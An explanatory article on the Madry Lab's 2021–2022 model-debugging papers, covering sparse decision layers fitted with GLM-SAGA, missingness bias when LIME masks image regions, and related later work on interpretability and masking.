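# The Madry Lab's work on model debugging: sparse decision layers, missingness bias and failure directions

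## What is model debugging, and what did the Madry Lab want from it?

Model debugging means finding unexpected or wrong behaviour in a trained machine-learning model and tracing its cause. Between May 2021 and June 2022, Aleksander Madry's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published three papers on debugging tools, mostly for networks that classify images.

Toxicity classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to flag abusive comments, showed the kind of fault the lab had in mind. By 2019 it was clear that existing classifiers associated the names of frequently attacked groups, such as religions, nationalities and sexual identities, with toxicity. A harmless comment that mentioned being Catholic could get a higher toxicity score for that word alone. That year Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, ran a public contest to build a classifier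 without this fault, according to the lab's blog post *Debuggable Deep Networks*.

The usual check on a classifier would not have caught this shortcut. Developers hold back part of the labelled data, run the finished model on it and calculate the share of right answers. The shortcut mostly works on this test data, as it does on the training data. Suppose the test set has 10,000 comments, 200 of them name a religion or a nationality, and 150 of those 200 are toxic because these groups attract so much abuse. A classifier that flags all 200 gets 150 right and 50 wrong. The 50 mistakes lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point, even though it has flagged every harmless comment that names a religion or a nationality.

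A separate accuracy figure for comments about religion would expose the problem, but someone has to suspect it first and then identify the comments that belong in the group. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021) point out that measuring the bias of one standard toxicity model had required new labels for identity and demographic group. More generally, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* that aggregate test scores are not enough to reveal patterns of failure. Casper's MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, also warns that test sets can miss some problems.

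### Spurious correlations and subpopulations

The link between a group's name and toxicity is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that occurs with a label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Image classifiers learn them too. Another of the lab's blog posts, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, mentions models that use radiologists' pen marks to help detect disease in medical images. Such a model may do well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data and badly on images without pen marks.

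Whether a pattern is spurious is partly a matter of judgement. For their experiments on photographs, Wong and colleagues called a pattern spurious if it lay in an object's surroundings and non-spurious if it was part of the object. They chose this rule because people can check it easily, but it is crude. It counts water around a snorkel as spurious, although water is fair evidence that the object is a snorkel, and it would accept a classifier that relied on an animal's fur and ignored its shape.

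A *subpopulation* is a group of examples within a class that share some trait. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses the running example of a model that classifies photographs of faces as "old" or "young". Old men and young women are over-represented in its training data, so the model can classify many faces correctly by using gender. It then does poorly on old women and young men, two subpopulations for which gender suggests the wrong label.

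Spurious correlations are only one reason a model does badly on a subpopulation. The training data may also contain too few examples of it, wrong labels, or corrupted images. The fix depends on the cause, since relabeling will not help if there are too few images. Debugging therefore includes finding the cause of errors as well as listing them.

### Deep features and the decision layer

One place to look for a cause is the end of the network. Wong and colleagues treat a deep network as two parts joined together. Everything up to the final layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the *deep features*. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, computes 2,048 of them. The final layer, which they call the *decision layer*, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With features $f_1, f_2, \dots$, weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ and a constant $b$, the score of a class is

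$$s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + b$$

Take an invented toxicity classifier with three features. The first is large when a comment contains insults, the second when it names a religion or nationality, and the third when it contains polite phrases. The weights for "toxic" are 1.5, 0.9 and −0.5, the constant is −0.4, and any score above zero means that the classifier flags the comment. For "Thank you, my family is Catholic too", the features might be 0, 2 and 1. The score is then

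$$1.5 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 - 0.4 = 0.9$$

and the classifier flags a friendly remark. Without the word "Catholic" the second feature drops to 0, the score falls to −0.9, and the comment passes. A person who reads the three weights can find this fault without a single test comment, because a positive weight on the second feature means that naming a religion always pushes the score up.

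If there are many classes, each has its own set of weights, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, has 2,048 weights for every class, or about two million in total. An ordinary network uses nearly all of them, which makes its decision layer *dense*. A dense layer is hard to interpret because the influence of one spurious pattern can spread over hundreds of small weights, none of which looks suspicious. Wong and colleagues therefore keep the deep features and fit a new, *sparse* decision layer that uses only a few of them per class, using a statistical technique called the elastic net.

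Real features also don't come with names like "insults", so someone has to work out what each one responds to. Even then, the weights explain only how the network combines its features, not how the earlier layers compute them. But the decision layer's only input is the deep features, so anything the model has learned about religion and toxicity can affect the answer only through them.

### Local and global explanations

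An account of the decision layer is a *global* explanation, which describes the model's behaviour in general. An example is "the classifier raises the score of any comment that names a religion". A *local* explanation covers one input, as in "the classifier flagged this comment because of the word 'Catholic'". Many of the best-known tools are local, including saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a single prediction.

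Wong and colleagues grant that such tools help people understand a given example. They class studies of single neurons as local too, since each covers only one piece of the network. But they are wary of generalising from these local findings to the whole model. They cite earlier research arguing that local explanations can mislead people about a model's overall decision process, and other studies showing that the explanations are easy to fool. One of the critical papers, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, proposed a simple sanity check: an explanation method should give different results for a trained network and for one with random weights, since the random network has learned nothing. A heat map that looks much the same for both cannot reveal much about what the trained network learned.

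Local tools also have practical limits, according to Wong and colleagues. With these tools alone, they write, it is often hard to flag a model's failure modes, or to judge whether an attempted repair worked, without a detailed study of the particular problem. A year later, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues made the milder claim that local explanations give no global view of a dataset's biases, at least unless someone goes through many of them by hand. If so, the obstacle is partly labour, and a patient analyst with a thousand heat maps might eventually find the biases, provided that each heat map is right. A local explanation is still the relevant kind for a user who wants to know why a filter blocked one particular comment.

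### How LIME works

The local method that matters most for the lab's papers is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It scores the parts of an input by switching them off at random and watching the output. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's outputs and no access to its inner workings. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the paper behind the blog post of the same name, apply it to a photograph in this way:

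1. Divide the image into regions, for example squares of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them.
2. Switch each region on or off at random. For a standard image network, "off" means that a plain colour, often black, covers the region.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its score for the class that it originally predicted.
4. Repeat with new random patterns, 1,000 times in all.
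5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded score from the pattern of regions that were on and off.
6. Read each region's weight in the linear model as its importance. The regions with the highest weights are the explanation.

The fit in step 5 is a *ridge regression*. Write $z_{ij} = 1$ if region $j$ is visible in altered image $i$ and $z_{ij} = 0$ if it is not, and let $y_i$ be the score that the model gave to that image. Ridge regression chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

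$$\sum_i \Big( y_i - b - \sum_j w_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term penalises errors in predicting the score. The second penalises large weights, with a strength set by $\lambda$, which makes the result vary less from one random sample to another. Other versions of LIME fit a sparse linear model instead, so most regions get a weight of exactly zero.

Suppose a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms is divided into three regions: the dog's head, the dog's body and the owner. The model's score for "dog" is 6 with everything visible, 2 without the head, 5 without the body and 6 without the owner. If the effects add up when more than one region is hidden, the regression gives weights close to 4 for the head, 1 for the body and 0 for the owner, so the head mattered most for this prediction and the owner did not matter.

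That condition may not hold. The model might need to see only one of the two regions, either the head or the body. Hiding one at a time then changes the score very little, while hiding both ruins it, and a sum of separate contributions cannot express that. LIME also assumes that a switched-off region is really gone. A word can be deleted from a sentence, but a standard image network cannot process a photograph with a hole in it, and Jain, Salman and colleagues found that the black squares used to hide regions can themselves affect the prediction.

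Wong and colleagues have doubts about local explanations, but they too use LIME, in their case to learn what a deep feature detects. They collect the images that activate the feature most strongly and run LIME on each to see which regions are responsible, so their global account of the model depends partly on a local method.

### A smaller goal than full interpretability

Wong and colleagues wanted tools that help a model's designers discover unexpected behaviour "(semi-)automatically". They call this a "more actionable intermediate goal" than explaining everything a network does, which is difficult because modern networks are so large and because it is hard to say what a good explanation should achieve, which often depends on the context. Experts had previously discovered most unexpected behaviour through long studies of one problem at a time. As deep learning spread to new fields, Wong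 and colleagues saw a strong case for general-purpose tools.

The bracketed "semi-" is accurate. In the 2021 paper, the software narrows down where to look, and people then inspect the features, describe the patterns they see and decide whether a pattern is a fault. That last decision would be hard to automate because it depends on what the model is for. An advantage of this smaller goal is that its results are easy to test. Anyone who suspects that a classifier reacts to the word "Catholic" can add the word to a few comments and see whether the score changes. It is much less clear how to test whether someone has understood a whole network.

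The three papers approach this goal in different ways. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, by Eric Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Madry, all at MIT, came out on 11 May 2021, and they presented it as a talk at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They wanted to know whether a network becomes easier to debug when its decision layer uses only a handful of features per class, and how much accuracy it loses.

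*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* followed on 19 April 2022 and was a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that year. Saachi Jain and Hadi Salman were joint first authors. Wong and Madry were again co-authors, along with Pengchuan Zhang, Vibhav Vineet and Sai Vemprala of Microsoft Research. They use "missingness" to mean the absence of part of an input, and they ask, "How do missingness approximations affect our ability to debug ML models?"

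*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* came out on 29 June 2022 and was a talk at ICLR in 2023. Jain was also joint first author of this paper, with Hannah Lawrence, and they wrote it with Ankur Moitra and Madry, all at MIT. They wanted to answer the question "How can we extract meaningful patterns of model errors on large datasets?" without anyone having to label the subpopulations beforehand. In the case of the faces, nobody would have to think of gender first. For each class, they look for a boundary between a model's right and wrong answers using CLIP, a separate model that maps images and text into one shared space.

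## Can a network be understood through a few features per class?

To build a sparse decision layer, Wong and colleagues record a finished network's deep features for every training example, rescale each feature to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and fit a new linear layer that predicts the labels from them. They fit a new layer instead of deleting weights from the old one (as engineers do to compress a network) because statisticians have long studied sparse linear models, and some methods for fitting them come with guarantees of optimality.

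### The elastic net

The method they chose is the elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005. In its simplest form, which predicts a single number, it finds the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\beta_0$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(x_i^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_i\right)^2+\lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of deep features of example $i$, $y_i$ is the target and $N$ is the number of examples. The first term measures the prediction error. Classification uses a loss based on class probabilities instead. The bracket penalizes large weights, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts.

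The zeros come from $\|\beta\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values. Shrinking a weight by 0.01 lowers this penalty by the same amount however small the weight already is, so a feature that barely reduces the error gets a weight of exactly zero. The other part, $\|\beta\|_2^2$, is the sum of squares used in ridge regression. A tiny weight adds almost nothing to it, so on its own it would leave nearly every feature in use.

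The sum of squares helps when features overlap. If two features are exact copies, weights of 1 and 0 have the same absolute sum as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so with an absolute-value penalty alone the choice between them is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 1 for the uneven split but 0.5 for the even one, so the elastic net keeps both features. An analyst looking for a fault would want to see both. Wong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in their timing tests, so the absolute-value part dominates.

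The right $\lambda$ depends on how much accuracy the user will give up, so the researchers compute a series of layers. They start with the smallest $\lambda$ that forces every weight to zero and lower it by a constant factor, over 100 values, to a thousandth of its starting value. Each solution is the starting point for the next. They then measure each layer's accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training data and pick the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. The 5% limit is only illustrative, and a stricter one would keep more features.

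### The GLM-SAGA solver

The usual program for fitting the elastic net, glmnet, adjusts one weight at a time, which makes it slow on millions of examples and hard to run in parallel. Wong and colleagues wrote a replacement that runs on graphics processors. They called it GLM-SAGA, after "generalised linear model" and SAGA, an existing optimisation algorithm.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates from a small batch of examples how to change the weights. The estimate is noisy, so the steps have to shrink over time. SAGA reduces the noise by remembering the last gradient of every example. That would normally take far too much memory, but in a linear model the gradient of example $i$ is just its features multiplied by its residual, $a_i = x_i^\top\beta+\beta_0-y_i$. The features are already on file, so the solver needs to store only the residual, one number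 per example and class instead of 2,048. Each update is then

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta-\gamma\,(g-g'+\bar g)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient on the current batch, $g'$ is the gradient for the same batch rebuilt from the stored residuals, and $\bar g$ is the average of the stored gradients over all examples. Near the solution the residuals hardly change, so $g$ and $g'$ almost cancel and the update follows the average over the whole dataset. A fixed step size therefore works.

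This update almost never lands on exactly zero. After it, the solver applies a *proximal step* to each weight:

$$\beta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\dfrac{\beta-\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta>\lambda_1\\[2mm] \dfrac{\beta+\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta<-\lambda_1\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda_1=\gamma\lambda\alpha$ and $\lambda_2=\gamma\lambda(1-\alpha)$. (The paper's own version lacks the minus sign in the second condition.) Take $\lambda_1=0.05$ and $\lambda_2=0.01$. A weight of 0.30 becomes $0.25/1.01\approx0.2475$, while a weight of 0.03 becomes 0. Its feature returns only if a later update pushes the weight past 0.05 in one go.

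GLM-SAGA took 33 minutes to compute the series of layers for 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 2,048 deep features, while glmnet took 776 minutes. With only 1,000 photographs, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes while GLM-SAGA took 9. Hardware accounts for part of the difference, since glmnet ran on a six-core processor and GLM-SAGA on a graphics card. GLM-SAGA needed about six hours for all of ImageNet.

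### What sparsity costs

The ImageNet layer needs only 20 to 30 features per class, and a toxicity classifier needs fewer than ten. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for several tasks, and the accuracy that remains when a layer uses only the $k$ features with the largest weights. Places-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of scene, and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) contains sentences to label as positive or negative. The image networks are ResNet-50s, and the text classifiers are versions of the language model BERT.

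| Task | $k$ | Dense layer | Dense, top $k$ only | Sparse layer | Sparse, top $k$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 74.03 | 58.46 | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| Places-10 | 10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 77.40 |
| SST | 5 | 91.51 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |
| Insults | 5 | 72.72 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 |

The loss in accuracy is small on ImageNet and close to six points on Places-10, while the insult classifier improves. The top-$k$ columns matter because one could debug a network with less work by keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights. On SST that would be badly misleading, because the top five features give 53.10%, little better than chance, while all the other features together give 91.28%.

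Wong and colleagues write that the top features of dense layers consistently fail to capture the full performance, but Places-10 is an exception in their results. There the dense layer loses no accuracy when it uses only its top ten features, and it still reaches 81.20% without those ten. The features are so redundant that quite different sets of them can suffice. A sparse layer shows one sufficient set, but the original network may depend on a different one.

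### Can people predict the model?

Wong and colleagues tested whether a sparse layer is easier to understand in a study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task showed workers five features and their weights for one ImageNet class, without naming the class. The features were drawn at random from those with a substantial weight for that class. Each was shown as a *feature visualisation*, an image synthesised to activate the feature as strongly as possible. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the class, whether or not it actually belonged.

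Over about 1,000 tasks for each layer, the workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the correct photograph came from a class other than the hidden one, they were still right 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer. This suggests they were predicting the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, and not just identifying the hidden class.

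However, according to the appendix, the study used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to fool it, rather than the ordinary ResNet-50 with 72.24% accuracy. Adversarially trained networks tend to have features that people can recognise, whereas visualisations for standard networks are often hard to make out. The sparse layer in the study had an accuracy of 57.65% and used an average of 39 features per class. The study is good evidence that sparsity helps when the features are already legible, but it doesn't show how well people would do with an ordinary network.

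The five pictures also covered about an eighth of what the sparse layer used for a class, and presumably a far smaller share of what the dense layer used. This difference in coverage may explain some of the gap. The dense layer's disadvantage is fair, though, since nobody would look through 2,048 pictures per class.

### Finding faults in text classifiers

For text, Wong and colleagues represented each feature with a word cloud. They ran LIME on every sentence of a validation set, averaged each word's effect on the feature, and displayed the 30 words with the highest averages. They used these clouds to compare two toxicity classifiers, Toxic-BERT, which was known to treat the names of identity groups as signs of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT, whose developers had trained it to avoid this.

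In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, such identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for features that count towards toxicity. In the dense version they made up only 7.5%, even across the ten features with the largest weights, so an analyst could easily have missed the problem. In Debiased-BERT the words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity but made up 43% of the clouds for features that count *against* it, so the training had apparently reversed the bias.

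Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of them as non-toxic. The original Debiased-BERT classified 62.2% of the same comments as non-toxic.

This is the most convincing result in the paper, because the sparse layer suggested a fault that nobody was looking for and the original model had it. The size of the effect is less clear. In the three examples printed in the paper, the score starts at 0.51 or 0.52, just above the threshold of 0.5, and falls by 0.03 to 0.06. Small changes in score can therefore change many classifications, and a comparison with a neutral word would help show how much of the effect is due to religion.

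The word clouds also made it possible to change a sentiment classifier's answer deliberately. A program finds a word in the sentence that makes a feature support the current answer, and replaces it with one that pushes the feature the other way. Changing "something likable about the marquis" to "something irritating about the marquis" lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.34. Such swaps changed the sparse model's answer 73.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the dense model. A random negative word will often make a positive sentence negative anyway, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

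### Finding faults in image classifiers

For photographs, annotators looked at images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and described what they had in common. They could name a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense one. Some patterns were in the surroundings, such as water for "snorkel" and a chain-link fence for "ballplayer". When Wong and colleagues edited these patterns into photographs of other things, the sparse model consistently changed its prediction to the expected class, while the dense model did so only in some cases.

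They also traced individual errors. Suppose the network labels a photograph $p$ when the right label is $l$. Feature $i$, with value $f_i$, contributes

$$\gamma_i=(w_{p,i}-w_{l,i})\,f_i$$

to the wrong answer's lead over the right one. They set the feature with the largest contribution to zero and checked whether the prediction became correct. According to the main text, this worked for over 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. For the adversarially trained network the appendix gives 26%, or 5,673 images.

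This can diagnose an error but can't correct it while the model is in use, because the formula needs the right label, which nobody has at that point. The diagnosis can still suggest a fix. If the network predicts "maracas" when it detects red tips, its designers can add training photographs of maracas without red tips.

Annotators checked 1,330 of the 5,673 images. Without knowing either label, they judged that the responsible feature's visualisation matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. In 60.1% of cases, they judged it a better match than the top feature of the correct class. So the pattern usually was in the photograph, and the network's mistake was how much weight it gave that pattern.

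### The sparse model is a replacement

All of this analysis describes a new model. The elastic net is fitted to the labels rather than the old layer's outputs, so the two models need not make the same mistakes. With accuracies of 74.03% and 72.24%, they could in principle disagree on more than half of the ImageNet test images.

A simplified model can mislead even when it closely imitates the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained language models on controlled tasks, such as balancing brackets, and simplified their internal representations. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on tests of generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes only the simplified version did. The study did not cover sparse decision layers, but its simplified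 models were least reliable on unusual inputs, which are largely what debugging is about. A fault found in the sparse model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis and tested on the original, as with "christianity".

Another option is to deploy the sparse model. Its decision layer then describes the model people rely on, though accuracy falls by about two points on ImageNet and six on Places-10. The names for its features still come from LIME, visualisations and annotators, any of which may be wrong.

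A feature can also explain little because it is nearly the same as the class being predicted. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, applied GLM-SAGA to a newer set of ResNet-50 weights and reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with an average of 1.1 features per class. Many of those features must be close to detectors for a single class, and learning that the network answers "Rottweiler" because its Rottweiler feature is active doesn't explain much.

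### Later uses and alternatives

GLM-SAGA is mainly used in *concept bottleneck models*. These networks first predict named concepts, such as "indicator lights" or "control knobs", and then predict the class from the concepts alone. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) fit the final step with GLM-SAGA, as several earlier designs do, again with $\alpha=0.99$. They extract candidate concepts from a trained network, then use GPT-4.1 to name them and label example images. On ImageNet, their model reaches 72.18% accuracy when five concepts on average account for 95% of a decision, compared with 76.15% for the original network. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also recommends the elastic net for using its own hierarchical design in practice.

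With enough concepts, a dense final layer can reconstruct the network's original features from the concept scores, regardless of what the concepts mean. This *leakage* can be severe enough that random words work about as well as real concepts. Sparsity also makes leakage harder, but does not always prevent it. De Santis and colleagues found that one earlier model, given random words, came close to the original network's accuracy on bird photographs while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Its training labels marked each concept as present only in images of particular classes, so learning the concept was almost the same as learning the class. The researchers also concede that how the concepts are predicted is still a black box, and the 2021 method left much the same gap.

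Norrenbrock and colleagues object to the sparse layer itself. GLM-SAGA controls only the average number of features per class, so one class may have two and another twelve. Each class also has its own real-valued weights and a constant, which makes classes hard to compare. Their alternative, QPM, gives every class exactly five features from a shared pool of 50, all with a weight of one and no constant. In their example, Rottweiler and Doberman share four features and differ only in one for the head. As one would expect, the model confuses the two breeds when the head is hidden.

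On ImageNet, QPM reaches 74.2% accuracy with five features per class, compared with 58.0% for GLM-SAGA with an average of five and 76.1% for the dense network. But QPM retrains the whole network after assigning the features, while GLM-SAGA leaves them unchanged. QPM is therefore the better choice for building a readable classifier, but less useful for diagnosing an existing one. Giving every class the same number of features seems to contribute little to QPM's accuracy, so the main argument for it is readability. Letting the number vary lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 84.3% on birds and made no significant difference on cars.

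Similar work in astronomy draws on other research into sparse networks. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) trained a network that keeps only its four most active features, out of 512, for each image of a galaxy. Two features were enough to predict the abundance of oxygen in a galaxy's gas to within about 22%, nearly as well as an ordinary network. Reading these two features also exposed a spurious correlation in the data. One of them responds to blue disks seen edge-on and lowers the estimate. Wu traces this partly to the telescope survey, whose instruments pick up more light from a galaxy's oxygen-poor outskirts when it lies edge-on.

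Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI extended sparsity from the final layer to a whole small language model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They found that the parts responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in comparable dense models. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense ones of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

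## Does hiding part of an image show what a model relies on?

LIME's explanations are informative only if hiding a region removes its content without adding anything, and for most image networks there is no simple way to do that.

A ResNet-50 is a *convolutional network*, which means its layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so every pixel must have a value. Suppose a 3-by-3 filter has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On an even grey surface of brightness 0.6, the result is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. Where the left column lies over the grey and the right column over a black square of brightness 0, the result is −1.8. The square therefore adds an edge that was not in the photograph, as well as hiding what was beneath it.

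Besides black, developers fill the gap with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise. They may also blur the region, but this leaves some of the evidence in place, since even a heavily blurred photograph is often recognisable. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain and colleagues call the distortion these fillings cause *missingness bias*.

### What black squares do to a ResNet-50

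Jain and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, then removed the squares step by step. They tested three orders of removal, which were random, most salient first and least salient first. For both networks, they ranked the squares using saliency maps from a ResNet-50. This ranking is rough, but it mostly puts the foreground ahead of the background.

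On complete photographs, the ResNet's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. With half the squares blacked out at random, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle. The mistake is understandable, since a picture covered in scattered black squares does look like a crossword, but it doesn't show which parts of the flatworm mattered.

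The ResNet's labels also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least salient squares first, although those should matter least. The researchers measured how far the new labels were from the original ones using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were largely unrelated to its original ones. The transformer's label stayed the same much longer, and when it changed, the new label was usually related to the original, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

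The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks, with other colours and with irregular regions. Blurring and very large squares reduced it but didn't remove it. The pattern of the mask seems to matter as much as the amount hidden. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of masking, was 18% when black squares appeared at random and 34% when they covered the most salient parts first. Hiding the most salient parts first did less damage because they tend to lie together, and one large black patch looks less like a maze than scattered squares do.

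### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A vision transformer can leave a region out altogether:

1. Cut the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Turn each square into a list of numbers, called a *token*, that also encodes the square's position.
3. Delete the tokens of the squares to be hidden.
4. Pass the remaining tokens through the network's attention layers, which accept a set of any size, and read off the class.

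This works because an attention layer computes a weighted average over whichever tokens are present. For token $i$ and the set $S$ of remaining tokens, the result is

$$o_i=\sum_{j\in S}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $v_j$ is the content that token $j$ contributes and $s_{ij}$ measures its relevance to token $i$. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the third is deleted, the other two get weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and nothing stands in for the missing one. A black square, by contrast, would still have a token and a share of the average.

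The transformer's advantage comes partly from token dropping and partly from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer too, it still showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped tokens.

### What the bias does to LIME

If the filling were neutral, its colour would not affect the explanation. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength, and compared the lists of top regions for all 28 pairs of colours. They measured agreement as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. Two random lists of 20 out of 196 regions would share about two, for an agreement of roughly 2/38, or 0.05. The ResNet's explanations agreed hardly more than random ones did.

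For the transformer with dropped tokens, the agreement was perfect, but only because dropping tokens involves no colour. Such consistency doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model, since a method that always highlighted the top left corner would be just as consistent.

The *top-k ablation test* is a better check. It removes the $k$ regions that an explanation ranks highest and counts how often the prediction changes. If the explanation is good, removing only a few regions should change the prediction. Jain and colleagues tested a transformer and a ResNet, each with its own LIME explanations, those of a second network of the same design trained from a different random start, those of the other architecture, and random ones. The transformer's own explanations changed its predictions most often, followed by those of the second transformer, while the ResNet's explanations and the random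 ones changed few. On the ResNet, all four kinds, including the random ones, did about equally well.

The ResNet's explanations may still be right. The test also hides regions with black squares, which change the predictions wherever they fall, so it can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. For debugging, this is nearly as serious as having wrong explanations, because a developer can't know which heat maps to trust. The transformer's result has a milder limitation. LIME and the test both drop tokens, so the result shows that LIME predicts how the model reacts to dropped tokens. The model may react differently to a real photograph without the object.

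### Masking inside a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed *layer masking*, a method for convolutional networks that is similar to token dropping. It carries the mask through the network. Before the network applies each filter, the method fills a narrow strip inside the masked area with the average of the nearest visible values to avoid a sharp edge. It also discards outputs that depend only on hidden positions. With half the squares removed at random, a ResNet-50 kept over 70% accuracy on ImageNet without retraining.

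LIME improved too. After the researchers greyed out the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest, accuracy on 512 images fell to 70% when LIME had used black squares, 61% with grey squares and 33% with layer masking. A bigger fall means LIME had found squares that mattered more to the model.

They also showed that the outline of a mask can reveal what it hides. A black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the network may still give the right answer, and a developer would wrongly conclude that it relies on the background. Masking can also make the background seem less useful to the network than it is. With the bird blacked out, the ResNet often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

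### Retraining on masked images

Another remedy is to train networks on masked images. In *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), a test for comparing explanation methods, researchers remove the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The better the explanation, the more accuracy should fall. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the original images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the masked images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the masked images looking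 unlike its training images.

Jain and colleagues adapted the idea by retraining both networks with a random half of the squares removed. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions much longer as squares were removed, and the top-k test now distinguished its explanations from random ones. Retraining changed the transformer's behavior little, which suggests that dropped tokens had not affected it much before.

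The repaired ResNet is a different model from the original, a drawback that Hooker and colleagues acknowledged in their own method. This matters most for the faults that debugging is meant to find. Suppose a hospital's network detects disease from a radiologist's pen marks. Retraining hides the marks in about half of the images, so the new network has to learn other signs of disease and may rely on the marks less than the hospital's network does.

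Retraining also doesn't make ROAR a reliable test of explanations. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of hiding half of each bird photograph, neither of which used information about the model. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed one random rectangle. ROAR thus gives better scores to compact masks. Blurring a heat map can't add information about the model, but it makes the mask more compact, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

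The shape of the mask may have helped LIME in the transformer's top-k test too, if LIME's top regions were clustered on the object while the random ones were scattered. Mask shape probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the twin network's explanations were presumably just as compact but did worse than the transformer's own.

### What this means for the 2021 paper

A year earlier, Wong and colleagues had used LIME to interpret a ResNet's deep features, fitting it to each feature's activation. The 2022 tests concerned class scores and predictions. Neither paper measured how much the bias distorts explanations of single features.

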